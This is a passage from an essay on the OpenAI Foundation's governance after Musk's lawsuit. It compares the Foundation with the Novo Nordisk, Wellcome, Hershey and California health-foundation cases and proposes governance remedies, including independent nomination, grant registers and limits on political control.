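The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form told jurors to skip the remaining questions once they found that the claims had been filed too late, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk promised to appeal. He asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on these claims, because his competition claims were still pending and an appeal normally has to wait until the whole case ends. By mid-August she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had also sent the parties to mediation, so a private settlement could end the dispute without any ruling on the mission.

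The case gives some support to the restrictions on donors, because Musk runs a competitor and the remedies he sought could have crippled OpenAI just as his own company was catching up. Still, the trial made public Kolter's sworn account of the delays the SSC had requested, which no regulator had disclosed. The time limit is less of a problem for the state, since California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

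### Four older cases

Musk's case left open how a charity should run a company it controls. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has the arrangement most like OpenAI's. It owns about 28 percent of the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company but has about 77 percent of the votes, and its charter forbids it from selling the controlling shares. This has protected the company from takeovers and supported grants of more than $1 billion a year. It has also tied the foundation to one industry, and Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and late 2025.

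The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that critics consider the Danish foundation's board fully independent, unlike that of OpenAI's foundation. But in November 2025 the Danish foundation's chair also became chair of Novo Nordisk, after a dispute in which the company's chair and six other directors left. A bigger difference is that medicines regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk can sell a drug, whereas no American regulator has to approve a new AI model. Patients therefore have another safeguard if Novo Nordisk's foundation becomes a lax owner.

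The Wellcome Trust in Britain took the opposite course. Henry Wellcome left it his entire drug company when he died in 1936. The trust sold about a quarter of the shares in 1986, reduced its stake to about 40 percent in 1992 and sold the rest to a rival, Glaxo, in 1995. It now has a diversified endowment of more than £35 billion and is one of the world's largest funders of medical research. But the company's managers opposed the last sale, and thousands of people lost their jobs in the merger. The trust had no duty to supervise the company afterwards. Wellcome is a good model for how the OpenAI Foundation could sell ordinary shares over about a decade, but not for giving up control.

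Pennsylvania stopped a similar sale in 2002. The Hershey Trust Company, which manages the endowment of a school for disadvantaged children, controlled about 77 percent of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. When the trust company tried to sell that stake to diversify, residents of Hershey feared for the town's factories. The attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction, and the trustees gave up the sale.

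In a 2008 study, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that the attorney general's intervention in the Hershey sale cost the school's trust about $850 million. They compared movements in Hershey's share price with what the wider market would predict. The shares gained more than 25 percent on news of the sale and lost nearly 12 percent when the trustees cancelled it. The estimate reflects what investors expected at the time, and the shares later rose several-fold. But the attorney general, who was meant to protect the children's endowment, mainly defended local jobs. In 2016, by contrast, the state used the same powers to obtain term limits for long-serving trustees after an inquiry into pay and conflicts of interest.

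California's health foundations show what a determined state can win. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, moved much of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it to investors. At first it offered the public very little. Regulators, legislators and consumer groups pressed for more, and the 1996 conversion gave more than $3 billion to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The foundations had their own boards and reduced their WellPoint shareholdings, so they could fund critics of insurers.

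In the Chronicle, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation sees these conversions as proof that charitable assets need independent governance. She is right about grantmaking, but the health foundations did not have to stop WellPoint from doing anything dangerous. A state that copied this model exactly would separate OpenAI's charity from the company. The SSC's power over releases would then be lost unless the state gave it to another body.

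### Do foundation-owned companies perform badly?

Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as other listed Danish companies on share returns, accounting profits and market value. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do poorly, since a foundation has no owner who gets rich by pushing managers to perform. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned firms also borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and were more likely to survive.

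These studies compare existing firms rather than running experiments, and founders may have given foundations their strongest companies, which would have survived under any owner. Jones notes in *Enterprise Foundations* that American evidence is scarcer because the limit on private foundations' business holdings makes foundation-owned firms rare. The research is good evidence against the claim that a foundation will ruin a business, but it does not show that a foundation makes a business safer. The low turnover of managers could reflect either the foundations' patience or their unwillingness to confront managers.

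### Five further remedies

**Independent nomination.** The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. An outside panel, perhaps of universities and scientific academies, could instead nominate people who have no ties to OpenAI. Only two of the board's 11 directors serve the Foundation alone. A majority would take six, so four of the nine shared directors would have to give up a seat. This is the most valuable of the five reforms, because the Foundation's board can overrule or weaken most other checks.

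The Foundation could keep a public register that lists each grant within a month, with the reasons for it, and every director's dealings with both the charity and the company. Many British funders, including Wellcome, already publish their grants in a common data format. The register would cost very little, and journalists could use it to spot a pattern of favouritism without a subpoena.

People outside the programme's staff should check whether its grants worked. They also need to see a sample of the applications the Foundation rejected.

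**Citizens' panels.** OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, when it convened a commission of nonprofit leaders. The commission held forums across California and recommended more transparency and a clearer separation between charity and business. Its advice was not binding, and it disbanded after reporting. A standing panel with the right to a written reply would be harder to ignore. Its members could say a lot about which risks people most want to reduce, but they would be poorly placed to judge an alignment proposal. The panel would also need members from outside California to speak for humanity as a whole.

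**A fixed end date**, such as 20 years, keeps a fund from holding its money forever and limits the harm its board can do if it strays from the fund's purpose. The end date should apply to the grants but not to the Class N shares, because someone will still have to supervise OpenAI after the money runs out.

None of these has much force if the Foundation can drop it whenever it likes. The attorneys general could write the most important ones into their agreements and let a named outside body sue if their own offices don't act.

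### How much control should politicians have?

Giving the public more power over the fund also gives more power to whoever holds office. The attorney general in the Hershey case was seeking votes from people who worked at the factories. In 2025, during a dispute with Harvard University, President Trump said he would take away its tax exemption, although federal law forbids a president to order tax investigations of particular organisations. A safety fund that paid for research embarrassing to the government could face the same threat.

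The present arrangement offers some protection, because California and Delaware supervise the Foundation separately and either would need a court's help to force a change on it. But an official who prefers to avoid a fight with a large local employer can choose not to act.

Fixed rules would limit both dangers. An official who checks whether the Foundation paid out 5 percent, or published its grants on time, has little room to punish an enemy or excuse a friend, far less than one who decides whether a grant benefits humanity. The state should therefore enforce the amounts, deadlines and conflict-of-interest rules, and leave the choice of research to independent directors.
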